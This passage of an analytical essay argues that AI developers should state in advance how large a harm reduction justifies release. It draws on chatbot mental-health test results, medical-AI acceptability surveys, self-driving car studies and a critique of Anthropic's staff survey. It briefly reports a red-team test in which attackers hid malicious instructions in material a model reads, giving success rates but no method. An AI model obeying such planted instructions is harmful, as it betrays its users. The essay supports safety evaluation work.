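The claim also has to name particular failures. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported on research in which chatbots recognised distress well but often failed to refer users to help. A developer that counted only missed signs of distress would have reported good results for the same chatbots. In August 2026, Transluce, an independent group that tests AI models, graded 14 behaviours using more than 50,000 simulated conversations. Recent models almost never endorsed suicide, but they would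 still help with creative writing about it, even when details suggested that users were writing about themselves. Whether such help counts as a harm has to be decided before the test.

The choice of unit can change the result as much as the choice of harm. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual factual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but that GPT-5.5's responses contained an error only 3% less often. According to OpenAI, the new model makes more claims per response and so has more chances to be wrong. A patient who acts on a whole response would notice little of the 23% improvement in individual claims.

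Long conversations raise the same problem. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, a user who receives 50 answers has about a 39% chance of seeing at least one that is harmful. Failures probably cluster in some conversations, which would lower that figure, but a rate per message is still a poor measure of the risk to one person. OpenAI's standard tests grade only the last answer in a conversation, while its newer tests simulate a user who reacts to the model and grade every answer. For people in crisis, the share of users who receive any seriously harmful answer seems a better measure than the failure rate from either kind of test.

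### Compared with what, and out of how many

In Transluce's simulations, the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model. For the older GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, the range was 69% to 82%. Comparing the best new result with the worst old one gives a 98% reduction, while comparing the worst new result with the best old one gives 48%. A developer that has not named its baseline can pick the more flattering comparison after seeing the results. For an update, the natural baseline is the model that users would otherwise keep. For a new product, it is whatever people use now, which may be another chatbot, a search engine or nothing.

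The developer also has to test the baseline and the new model together. In May, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 Instant scored 91.3% in simulated conversations about self-harm, meaning that 8.7% of its answers broke the company's policies. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported 83.9%, or 16.1% violations, for a model and test with the same names. GPT-5.6 Sol had 9.9% violations, which looks slightly worse than the May figure and much better than the August one. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and test conversations change, and that it sometimes retests later versions of a model.

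A percentage also hides how common the harm is. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of users in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It estimated that 0.15% of users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. For heightened emotional attachment, it estimated 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. These shares are small, but Bentley (2026) estimates that roughly 1.2 million people a week indicate a suicide plan or intent to ChatGPT. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users, and 0.15% of that total would be at least 1.35 million.

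OpenAI did not publish how often answers in live traffic fell short before the update, so outsiders cannot work out how many bad answers the 65% reduction represents. About 500 in every million messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If one in ten of those received a bad answer, a 65% reduction would prevent about 33 bad answers per million messages; if one in a hundred did, about three. Someone who would put up with a cautious chatbot to prevent 33 bad answers might not do so to prevent three. Respondents should therefore see both the relative and the absolute reduction, and the claim should state which one will count if the baseline differs from what was expected.

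Rare events are also hard to measure. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 100 messages in a million show signs of psychosis, and a detector finds 90 of them but also flags one in every 1,000 ordinary messages. It then flags about 1,000 ordinary messages, so more than nine in ten of its alarms are false. A developer who relies on that detector alone could mistake a change in how the model handles ordinary conversations for a change in how it treats people in crisis.

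### Severity and wrongful refusals

Giving severe failures more weight can change how large a reduction looks. Suppose a model produces 100 minor failures and one severe one, and a safeguard removes 50 of the minor failures but not the severe one. The number of failures falls by almost half. If a severe failure counts as much as 100 minor ones, the weighted total falls from 200 to 150, a reduction of only a quarter.

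When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 as a coding assistant, it graded the severity of misbehaviour from 0 to 4. The model misbehaved slightly more often than its predecessor, but OpenAI found that nearly all the misbehaviour was of low severity. The rate at level 3 was 0.01% for both models, and neither reached level 4. Whether GPT-5.5 looks worse than its predecessor therefore depends on whether one counts all misbehaviour or only severe cases.

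The weights are value judgments, like the requirement itself, and they can decide the outcome. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues) compared ten models on hundreds of measures and found that the rankings changed with the weights. It is simpler to keep severe harms separate and ask for a requirement for each.

Separate results also show which harms increase while the total falls. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes tests with more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI introduced a mode for teenagers in August 2026. Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay, but others failed and some got worse. Similarly, in OpenAI's October 2025 update, the share of wrong answers on a test of factual questions rose from 49% to 52% while the mental-health scores improved.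 A respondent might want to know about such increases before deciding how much improvement is enough.

The claim should also state the burden on legitimate users. Of a million messages, about 999,500 show no sign of suicidal thoughts. If a safeguard wrongly blocks one in 1,000 of these, it blocks about 1,000 legitimate messages, twice as many as the 500 it is meant to handle better. Respondents need both counts, though how they should weigh them is a separate question.

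OpenAI gave no rate of wrongful refusals for the October update, but its later *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model that handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and was less likely to refuse harmless ones. When a model improves in both respects, respondents don't have to weigh safer handling of harmful requests against more wrongful refusals, though they may still want a larger reduction in harm.

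### What OpenAI required of its own updates

Neither the October 2025 announcement nor the addendum states how large a reduction the update had to achieve. The 65% to 80% reduction was a result, and neither document shows what OpenAI would have done if the figure had been 30%. In its 2026 system cards, OpenAI says it tests whether a model's behaviour meets "our safety bar", but gives no number for the bar.

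OpenAI's later results are harder to interpret than its original ones. In May 2026 it described changes that help ChatGPT recognise warning signs from earlier in a conversation or in previous ones. According to *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), safe responses in long conversations "improved by 50%" in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% where the user might harm others. In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, the improvements were 39% and 52% respectively.

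OpenAI gave no starting rates and did not say whether the percentages were relative, so nobody could check the result against a required reduction in harm. If safe answers rose by half from 60% to 90%, unsafe answers fell by 75%. If safe answers rose by half from 40% to 60%, unsafe answers fell by only a third. If OpenAI meant percentage points, a 50-point rise from 45% to 95% would cut unsafe answers by 91%.

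OpenAI's measures have also given conflicting results. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) reported that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October model on prepared mental-health tests and slightly better in live use, though with low statistical confidence. The prepared tests were typically very long conversations that already contained bad answers from earlier models, so they were closer to a worst case than to ordinary use.

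The conflict was sharper in August 2026. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers broke the policies, compared with 3.3% for the model it replaced, a statistically significant difference. OpenAI released the model anyway. It had seen no increase in undesired responses during live experiments, and it promised to keep monitoring and to investigate the discrepancy.

That decision may have been right, because live conversations are closer to the harm that matters. But OpenAI had warned in November that live experiments on such rare events have wide margins of error, so failing to see an increase is weak evidence that there was none. If the company had published in advance which measure it would use to decide, and how precise that measure had to be, readers could judge whether the release met its standard. The following month's model, GPT-6 Astra, improved on GPT-5.6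 Sol in simulated conversations on all three topics.

### When people adapt to the safeguard

People who want to misuse a model can try again, change their approach or use a different model, so a lower rate of harmful answers may not reduce harm by the same proportion. Clinicians running drug trials rarely face such deliberate opponents, although some infections and cancers become resistant to treatment.

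Suppose a safeguard halves the chance that a harmful request succeeds, from 10% to 5%. If attempts are independent, someone who tries *n* times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance of success per attempt. After 20 attempts, that probability is 88% without the safeguard and 64% with it, a relative reduction of 27%. After 50 attempts, the relative reduction is only 7%. Real attempts are not independent. People may learn from each refusal and succeed more often than this, but a model may also refuse some requests however often someone repeats them.

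Developers can measure part of this effect. In tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used simulated attackers that adjust to the model's answers, and the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of a stated number of attempts. OpenAI also reported a test by Gray Swan, an AI security testing firm, in which attackers hid malicious instructions in material the model had to read. Over 15 attempts per scenario, the attackers' estimated success rate was 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against its predecessor, a reduction of 69%. Because the number of attempts is stated, a respondent can ask whether 15 is realistic.

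Testing a single model doesn't show how many people go elsewhere for harmful help. If a safeguard stops 60 of 100 people who would have obtained harmful help from a model, but 40 of those 60 get equally useful help from another model, harm falls by 20%, even though the developer can truthfully say that its own model helped 60% fewer people. The 60% figure may be a fair way to judge the developer's own conduct, but a respondent who thinks it refers to total harm will overestimate what the safeguard achieves.

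Adaptation can also make harm fall by more than the test shows. Some people give up after a refusal, and repeated attempts give the developer more chances to notice and suspend an account. If a safeguard becomes well known, others may never try. A developer can measure how many blocked users try again on its own service, but for the other effects it will probably have to give respondents a range of estimates.

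### A claim that respondents can judge

The template below uses invented figures for a chatbot that talks to people in distress. For a misuse claim, the developer would count the people who obtain harmful help within a stated number of attempts. It would also state its estimate of how many would use another model instead.

> Model B reduces the number of users per 1,000 who receive a seriously harmful answer by at least X compared with model A, which is now in use. We will test both models with the same simulated users, who show signs of suicidal intent in conversations of up to 40 messages, and we will not choose the cases by how either model answered. An answer is seriously harmful if it encourages suicide or gives instructions for self-harm. We will report less serious failures, such as a missing helpline number, separately. Two clinicians who do not know which model wrote an answer will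 grade it, and a third will settle disagreements. With model A, 40 users in 1,000 receive a seriously harmful answer, which at present usage means about 2,000 people a week. We do not know how many of them come to harm because of it, but estimates range from 20 to 200. Model B wrongly refuses 3 in every 1,000 legitimate requests, compared with 2 for model A. If the number of affected users differs from our estimate, X will still be a number per 1,000, not a percentage of the baseline. What is the smallest measured value of X that would justify replacing model A with model B?

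## Choose whom to ask: domain experts, affected users and safety staff

The question at the end of that template could go to psychiatrists, people who have turned to a chatbot in distress, or the engineers who built model B. Who is asked affects the figure, as the surveys about stomach cancer and about itching in pregnancy showed. Researchers have since asked physicians, patients and the public how well an AI system should perform, and one AI company has surveyed its own staff on a related question.

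### Physicians and the public

Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, came close to asking for a decision value. In 2025 they mailed a questionnaire to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 adults in Sweden. About 225 physicians (45%) and 155 members of the public (31%) replied. The questionnaire described three tasks: sorting patients with chest pain, sorting patients with sore throats, and spotting a heart attack on an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. For each task it stated how well people perform now. Respondents then gave the largest number of cases an AI could acceptably miss and the largest number of patients it could acceptably refer unnecessarily.

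The answers for chest pain were as follows.

| Out of 100 patients | Nurse now | Physicians' limit for an AI | Public's limit for an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies missed | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| Needless referrals, among patients who need none | 66 | 50 | 50 |

The physicians required a 69% reduction in missed emergencies, and the public required a 100% reduction. Both groups required a 24% reduction in needless referrals. The pattern was similar in the other two tasks.

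The University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians* attributes the gap between physicians and the public over missed cases to different ways of weighing a missed illness against unnecessary tests. That explanation only partly fits the chest-pain answers. If physicians worried more than the public about unnecessary tests, they should have demanded a larger cut in needless referrals, but both groups demanded the same cut. Perhaps the physicians knew that no method of sorting patients catches every emergency, and their answer was partly a prediction of what AI could achieve.

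The public's limit of zero would be hard to use as a decision value. Suppose an AI misses one emergency in 1,000. Its chance of missing none, and so passing, is 90% in a test with 100 emergencies but below 1% in a test with 5,000. A developer required to show zero misses would therefore be most likely to pass by testing as little as possible.

A useless program could also achieve zero misses by declaring every patient ill, as Rasmus Arvidsson, one of the researchers, pointed out to the University of Gothenburg. Respondents gave their two limits as separate numbers, so they did not have to say how many needless referrals they would accept to catch one more emergency.

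The public's answer is still useful because it shows that few people would be satisfied with an AI only slightly better than the nurse. The physicians agreed, and both groups asked for more than many existing systems can do. Arvidsson and colleagues write that developers currently set performance targets largely themselves, and that often nobody knows how much they consider users' preferences.

Experts also disagree with each other. *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence* covered eye doctors, skin doctors, radiologists and radiation oncologists. Of these, 64% said that an AI used for screening must do better than the average specialist, and 80% said the same of an AI that helps a specialist reach a diagnosis. More clinicians set this standard for the use with more human supervision, perhaps because a specialist gains little from advice no better than their own judgment.

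About 21% of the radiologists, radiation oncologists and dermatologists wanted a screening AI to outperform even the best specialist, compared with 10.5% of the ophthalmologists. German surgeons were more divided. In *The use and future perspective of Artificial Intelligence*, 24% wanted a screening AI to equal the average experienced specialist, 23% wanted it to do better than that, and a further 18% wanted it to outperform specialists with more than 15 years' experience. Because answers vary this much among physicians, a developer should name the specialties it consulted and explain why it chose them, rather than say only that it "consulted physicians".

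### Why people ask more of a machine than of a person

At a hospital in Copenhagen, a program that reads X-rays for knee arthritis misclassified its first patient. The team had spent almost a year planning its use and had tested it against local experts, but had not decided what error rate was acceptable. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, describe how the team then surveyed the radiology department's staff at a morning conference in February 2022. The team asked how often human colleagues may make mistakes when reporting on knee arthritis, and then how often an AI may. The average answers of 44 people were 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI, so the staff allowed the AI 40% fewer errors.

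The program could not have met that standard. Its error rate in an earlier test was 13%, and human readers in research settings had erred in 10% to 14% of cases. Neither question included these rates. An error rate of 6.8% is about a third to a half lower than the human readers' rates. The staff may not have realised they were asking for such a large reduction, and those who had heard about the first patient may have answered more strictly as a result.

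This was a quick poll, and the researchers acknowledge its weaknesses. Secretaries and administrators took part as well as radiologists, but the poll did not record respondents' roles. Everyone answered the question about humans first. The researchers also excluded one person, who would have accepted errors in 30% of cases from humans and 80% from the AI. Including that person would raise the averages to 11.7% and 8.4% and shrink the gap by about a quarter, so the result is too sensitive to a single respondent to decide a release.

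*Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish interview study, found the same double standard. Participants were much more willing to forgive a radiologist than an AI for missing a cancer. They felt that it is human to make mistakes, but most expected technology in healthcare to work without errors.

Two of the women gave a better reason, which was that a radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited damage, while an AI's errors are systematic and could be catastrophic. If two radiologists each miss 5% of cancers, and their misses are unrelated, they both miss only 1 cancer in 400, whereas a second copy of the same AI misses every cancer the first missed. Radiologists' misses are partly related in practice, since some tumours are hard for anyone to see, but the point is still a sound reason to require more of one system that replaces many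 people, such as a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

Some of the other explanations have little to do with safety. Lenskjold et al. suggest that human colleagues have earned goodwill that a program lacks, and ask whether some staff fear being replaced by machines. A developer would want to know the reasons behind a strict answer, because concern about repeated errors is relevant to how much harm the system could do, while fear of losing one's job is not.

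The double standard is not universal. *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* asked patients with this eye disease to rank ways of deciding on their treatment. They cared most about the error rate and about whether someone or something checked the result. Whether a human or an AI decided mattered much less to them, although several wrote in their comments that AI should not be used at all. People's general attitude to AI seems to affect their answers less when they rank whole decision processes than when they are asked about AI directly.

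### Self-driving cars and the cost of asking for too much

The Copenhagen staff answered one question straight after the other, which encourages people to contrast the two. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, avoided this by asking each person about only one kind of car, human-driven or self-driving, chosen at random. They recruited people in public places such as parks and shopping malls in South Korea and China, and analysed answers from about 1,050 of them. Respondents rated the acceptability of a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people.

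The researchers then worked out, for each kind of car, the level of risk that a given share of people would accept. For the same share to accept them, self-driving cars had to be 5.5 times as safe as human-driven cars in South Korea and 4.7 times as safe in China, which means about 80% fewer deaths in both countries. For crashes that only damage property, the ratio was 3.5 in both countries.

These ratios are easy to apply to the wrong baseline. The Chinese ratio of four to five compares self-driving cars with the level of human-caused risk that respondents called acceptable, which was far below the real level. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reported it as a demand for cars four to five times as safe. It divided the real worldwide death rate, 17.4 per 100,000, by that ratio and got an acceptable rate of about three to five. This is at least 60 times the rate that half the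 Chinese respondents would accept from self-driving cars, which was no more than 0.05 deaths per 100,000.

The actual rate in China was 18.8 per 100,000. If we take these answers literally, self-driving cars would have to be 376 times as safe as present traffic. Present traffic would also be unacceptable, since it was about 90 times as dangerous as the level that half the respondents would accept from human drivers. Most of those people presumably still travel by road. Liu, Wang and Vincent note that people put up with more risk than they call acceptable because they want the benefits of cars. The survey questions were about deaths and barely covered what people would lose without cars, so the absolute figures are probably much stricter than respondents' considered views. A survey about a chatbot that mentioned only suicides would probably also produce figures that are too strict.

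A further experiment suggests why people answered differently for the two kinds of car. The researchers asked 292 students in China to imagine a ride with either a taxi driver or a self-driving car, each as safe as the average human driver. The students found the risk less acceptable in the self-driving car. Lower trust, rather than greater fear, explained the difference. Some may have doubted that the car was as safe as described. If so, part of a strict requirement is a margin for the chance that the developer's figures are wrong, and better evidence could reduce that margin without anyone changing their values.

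Strict requirements can also lead to more deaths. The policy researchers Kalra and Groves argued in 2017 that regulators should consider allowing self-driving cars once they are slightly safer than the average driver, because waiting leaves people exposed to worse drivers. Suppose human drivers in a region kill 1,000 people a year, and self-driving cars are twice as safe as those drivers now and will be five times as safe in five years. Over the next 15 years, 4,500 people would die if all traffic switched today, compared with 7,000 if everyone waited for the better cars. The difference would be larger if the cars improved only by driving on real roads, because waiting would also delay the improvement.

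Liu, Wang and Vincent reply that the lenient policy could backfire, because early self-driving cars would still cause many crashes and people might overreact and refuse to use them. In the imaginary region, if early crashes put half of all drivers off self-driving cars for the whole 15 years, 9,750 people die, more than if the region had waited. So even someone who cares only about the number of deaths has a reason to find out what the public will tolerate.

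The argument about delay applies most directly when a developer wants to replace a model with a safer one. If model B gives 20% fewer dangerous answers than model A and the requirement is a 40% reduction, rejecting B leaves users with A. The argument is weaker for a new product, because the alternative may be that people carry on without it. Respondents need to know what will happen if the product fails the requirement, because someone who thinks users would have no chatbot may give a different figure from someone who knows they would keep the old one.

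### What happened when a company asked its own staff

Before several releases, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, surveyed its employees about what a model could do. Employees were not asked what reduction in harm would be enough, so the surveys are no precedent for a decision value. They do show what can go wrong when a company questions its own staff about something that affects a release.

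Anthropic's safety policy at the time required additional safety work once a model could fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the model did so well on most of the automated tests that those tests could no longer rule this out. The company based its decision mainly on asking 16 technical staff whether, with three months of improvements to the software around it, the model would more likely than not be a drop-in replacement for such a researcher.

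Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who gave the last two answers. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different standard, or became more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 of 16.

Anthropic had a reason to check with the five, because several had given other answers that seemed to contradict their view, for instance that the model could not handle week-long tasks even with human help. But some of the eleven may have misread the question too, and checking only the unwelcome answers can move the result in just one direction. Suppose that 4 of 16 people truly believe a model can do the job, and that a quarter of each group misunderstands the question and gives the opposite answer. Six people then say yes, three of them by mistake, and ten say no,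 one of them by mistake. If the company contacts only the six, it corrects three of the four errors and counts three believers instead of four.

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the survey as part of an outside review of Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of its models. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several other faults:

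- The lowest probability that staff could choose was "under 50%", so someone who saw a 45% chance gave the same answer as someone who saw none.
- The survey's opening told staff that it was one of the main inputs to the company's decision, and a heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".
- METR doubted that people can judge well how AI affects their own work, partly because of its earlier trials with software developers.
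- There were only 16 replies. Even if all 16 had said no and had been a random sample of the staff, about one in six of their colleagues could still have disagreed, by the usual 95% standard.

One of the five people Anthropic contacted had also never directly answered the question. METR (2026) objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. The accurate result after follow-up was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not say. METR removed the objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

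METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. It also agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this judgment on its own tests and on months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report.

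A rule fixed in advance might have made the follow-up unnecessary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, stated that the company would rule out the danger if fewer than half of the respondents thought the model could completely automate a junior researcher and the median estimate of how much it multiplied their productivity was below three. The Opus 4.6 survey had no such rule. Its questions were slightly different, but its first answers would have easily passed the old rule, with 5 of 16 respondents saying yes or probably and a median estimate of doubled productivity. Anthropic could have reported those answers as the result. It printed them but gave the outcome as 0 of 16, although the survey itself had not been unanimous.

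Since then the company has relied less on surveys. The table shows the basis for its decisions about whether each model could automate research.

| Model | Staff surveyed | Could it replace an entry-level researcher? | Main basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 18, mostly heavy users | None thought so | Automated tests, the survey and general impressions |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16, from a wider range of roles | 5 said yes or probably at first; Anthropic reported none after follow-up | The survey |
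| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 18 | 1 said yes; 4 gave it a 50% chance within three months | The company's daily use of the model |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | None reported | Not applicable | Daily use, a capability index and internal measures of research speed |

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it suspected the numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, but this time it did not talk to them. That is an improvement, because the company left the first answers as the survey's result and readers can discount its guess. By then its policy used a different test, which was whether a model could replace all the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. One executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, concluded that the model was not close to replacing them after talking to employees and watching them work. Anthropic concedes that the basis for this qualitative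 judgment is hard to explain to outsiders.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 again gives most weight to the company's own experience of using the model. The other evidence includes an index that combines many test scores, and internal measures of how much AI speeds up the company's research, which it publishes only partly, for competitive reasons. Daily use probably reveals more about a model than a 16-person survey, but it is harder to check, because outsiders can criticise the wording of a question but not an executive's impressions. If a company set a decision value this way, nobody outside could tell whether it had chosen the figure before or after seeing the results.

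### What each group knows and what it stands to gain

Safety staff alone know which failures a safeguard's graders tend to miss, which legitimate requests its filter blocks, and how the test cases differ from real conversations. Respondents need this information before they can answer sensibly. But knowing these facts gives staff no special authority on how much harm is worth accepting.

Safety staff also have an interest in the answer. They may own shares in the company, and few would like to delay a product their colleagues have spent months building. A lower decision value makes release easier, just as a lower estimate of a model's abilities did in Anthropic's surveys. Some safety staff may instead be stricter than the public, because they spend their days reading harmful answers. Nobody seems to have measured this, but a company could ask them. It would be sensible to publish their figure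 separately and to take the requirement from people whose income does not depend on the company.

Outsiders can also have interests that bias their answers. A radiologist might demand too much of an AI for fear of losing their job, or too little because they are overworked. Lenskjold and colleagues raise both possibilities, and ask whether a slightly less accurate program might be worthwhile if it relieves overstretched staff. Enthusiasm can also bias an answer, as it seems to have done on the stomach-cancer trial's committee. Respondents should state such interests, and a developer could leave out those with the most at stake and check whether the figure changes.

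*Patients' Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics* reports that patients in focus groups feared companies would act on purely economic grounds and not validate their data properly. If the public shares these suspicions, it may not trust a requirement based on a company's survey of its own customers, even if the company ran the survey honestly. An independent body could run the survey instead.

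Independent review, however, requires that the reviewer be free to publish and that someone commission the review. METR's review of Anthropic's report was critical, and Anthropic redacted nothing, but the company could have vetoed publication under their agreement. METR says it wants to end such vetoes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's board, may request an external review of the company's risk reports. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so for the August 2026 report.

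People who will be exposed to a risk have a claim to be asked about it, even if they are not experts. A suicidal person bears the consequences if a chatbot gives them a dangerous answer, and neither a psychiatrist nor an engineer can consent to that risk for them. The usual objection is that ordinary people do not understand the technology. According to the University of Gothenburg, only about one in ten members of the Swedish public had used AI for health advice, so most of those who demanded zero missed emergencies had probably never tried the kind of tool they were judging.

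Respondents don't need to understand how a model works to say how bad it would be to miss an emergency, though the objection has some force. They do need to know how often the nurse misses one, what the AI would do differently and what disadvantages a stricter AI would have for them. The Swedish questionnaire included the first. The developer can supply the other two where respondents lack them, which is easier than giving engineers the experience of being a patient.

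A percentage may also fail to capture what exposed people want. Ploug and colleagues (2021) found that, for AI in healthcare, the Danish public cared most that physicians remain responsible for diagnosis and treatment, that the AI's advice is explainable, and that someone has tested the system for discrimination. None of these is a level of accuracy. Someone might accept an AI that misses 69% fewer emergencies only if a physician is responsible for the outcome. The claim shown to respondents should therefore specify who will be responsible and who will check the system's work. If the developer later removes the physician, the old figure no longer has the respondents' support.

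### People who are harmed but never use the product

In most drug trials, the people who might benefit from a treatment are also the ones who risk its side effects. With AI products, these are often different people. Someone whose voice or savings a fraudster steals using AI may never have used that AI themselves. Self-driving cars also put pedestrians at risk, including those who never ride in one. The students in the taxi experiment answered as passengers, so their answers leave out everyone outside the car. The larger survey asked about deaths among the whole population, which includes pedestrians.

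The DELTA2 guidance says a trial's target difference should matter to at least one stakeholder group. That is a reasonable minimum for deciding whether to run a trial, because patients can still refuse the treatment and physicians can decline to prescribe it. It is too weak for deciding whether to release an AI system that exposes people to risks they cannot refuse.

Suppose a company sells a voice-copying tool, and fraudsters use it to rob 500 people a year in a country of 50 million. One filter would cut the number of victims by 40% and block one legitimate request in 100. A stricter filter would cut it by 80% and block one in 10. Users might well call 40% enough, but the victims, who bear the harm and gain nothing from having fewer requests blocked, would have had no say. For such products, a figure should count only if people who might become victims have also had the chance to reject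 it.

Most members of a random sample of the public, like the Swedish one, would be possible victims of fraud, and many would not use the tool, so they would have less reason than its users to favour convenience. But the sample would almost never include anyone who had suffered the harm. With 500 victims a year among 50 million people, only about one in every 200 surveys of 500 people would include a victim from the past year. A developer would have to seek victims out through support groups or the police units that investigate fraud. Many victims would probably ask for zero harm, as the Swedish public asked for zero missed emergencies among patients with chest pain. They should see the same facts as everyone else about what the stricter filter blocks.

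Some harms have no identifiable group of affected people to consult. A biological attack that has not happened has no victims to survey, and almost everyone is at risk, including people in countries where the company may have no customers. Experts in public health or security can describe what such an attack would do, but they have no more right than the company's staff to accept the risk for everyone else. A government or an elected body has a better claim to decide for the public, though a government represents only its own citizens.

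## Run the elicitation and combine the answers

After choosing its respondents, a developer has to get a number from each of them and combine the numbers into one. Risk analysts do this by structured elicitation, in which they decide in advance what to ask and how to combine the answers, and record people's reasons. They designed most of these procedures for forecasts and other factual questions, so a developer has to adapt them to elicit a requirement.

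### Four ways to question a group

*A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA (Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate)* by Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026) cites a review that found 16 elicitation protocols, 11 of them built for a particular field such as nuclear power or food safety. The table compares four well-known ones.

| Protocol | First step | Second step | Final figure |
|---|---|---|---|
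| Delphi | Each person answers alone | Everyone sees a summary of the answers and answers again, once or more | A mathematical summary of the last round |
| IDEA | Each person answers alone | The group discusses its differences, then each person answers again in private | An average of the second answers |
| Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) | Each person answers alone | The group discusses its differences | One answer that the group agrees on |
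| Cooke's classical method | Each person answers alone, including test questions | The analyst scores the test questions | An average that gives more weight to people who scored well |

A Delphi study can include a large group spread across many countries. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 AI experts in three online rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Before the second and third rounds, they saw charts of everyone's answers and the anonymous reasons behind them, and could change their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. A study can lose a larger share of people at the start. *Choosing the target difference and undertaking and reporting the sample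 size calculation* (Sones, Julious and colleagues, 2018) reports that 162 people were invited to the Delphi study behind the DELTA2 guidance and 69 completed the first questionnaire.

IDEA needs only 10 to 20 people and a few weeks. Jiang and colleagues advise organisers to have two outside specialists check the wording, send everyone a file of the evidence, and begin with a practice question, such as tomorrow's temperature at noon. Each expert then gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best estimate, and their percentage confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. The facilitator shows everyone's answers without names and asks why they differ. About 15 minutes of discussion is usually enough for two quantities. The experts then answer again in private, and the analyst averages these second answers. Jiang and colleagues prefer live video because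 people who take part by email tend to be less engaged.

In SHELF, the experts agree on a combined answer instead of having their individual answers averaged. Jurek, Baltazar and colleagues (2021), in *Response (minimum clinically relevant change) in ASD symptoms after an intervention*, used it to ask five specialists how far a patient's score on an autism scale must fall before clinicians would call the change worthwhile. Each specialist privately wrote down a plausible range, a middle value and two points that split the range into three equally likely parts. After a discussion, the group had to agree on what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing all the arguments. A statistician drew the resulting probability curve on a screen. The specialists thought it gave too much weight to very small changes, so they adjusted their figures until the curve looked right to them.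 The final curve centred on a fall of about 4 points on a scale that runs from 15 to 60.

According to *Cumulative dietary risk characterisation of pesticides that have chronic effects*, this group answer is not supposed to be an average or a compromise, and the European Food Safety Authority recommends no more than six to eight experts. A developer could run SHELF with several hundred members of the public only by dividing them into dozens of groups.

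Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who prove to be better judges. As *The PHEM-B toolbox of methods for incorporating the influences on Behaviour* explains, experts answer some questions to which the researcher already knows the answers, and their results determine how much their other answers count. Suppose two experts each answer ten of these questions with a range they are 90% sure contains the truth. If the first expert's ranges contain it nine times and the second's only four, the first gets more weight, provided her ranges are not too wide to be useful.

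There is little evidence on which protocol works best. Jiang and colleagues say they cannot compare the protocols' accuracy where data are scarce, and they report mixed evidence even on how to average the answers. A comparison would also need questions whose true answers are later known, so it could show which protocol gives the best forecasts but not which gives the best requirements. Adapting a protocol is normal practice. *Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment* found that every study citing an existing protocol had needed to modify it significantly.

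### Which parts suit a requirement

Having people give their first answers privately is as useful for setting requirements as for making forecasts. If a senior psychiatrist announces that a 40% reduction is plenty, a former patient who had 80% in mind may keep quiet. Written reasons also help, because they show whether a person has answered the question the developer meant to ask.

A second round lets people correct misunderstandings. In the autism workshop, some specialists at first had trouble understanding what they were estimating. The facilitator explained that it was the smallest improvement clinicians would want to see, not the improvement they expected or hoped for, and two of the five then lowered the top of their range. Without the discussion, the result would have mixed requirements with forecasts.

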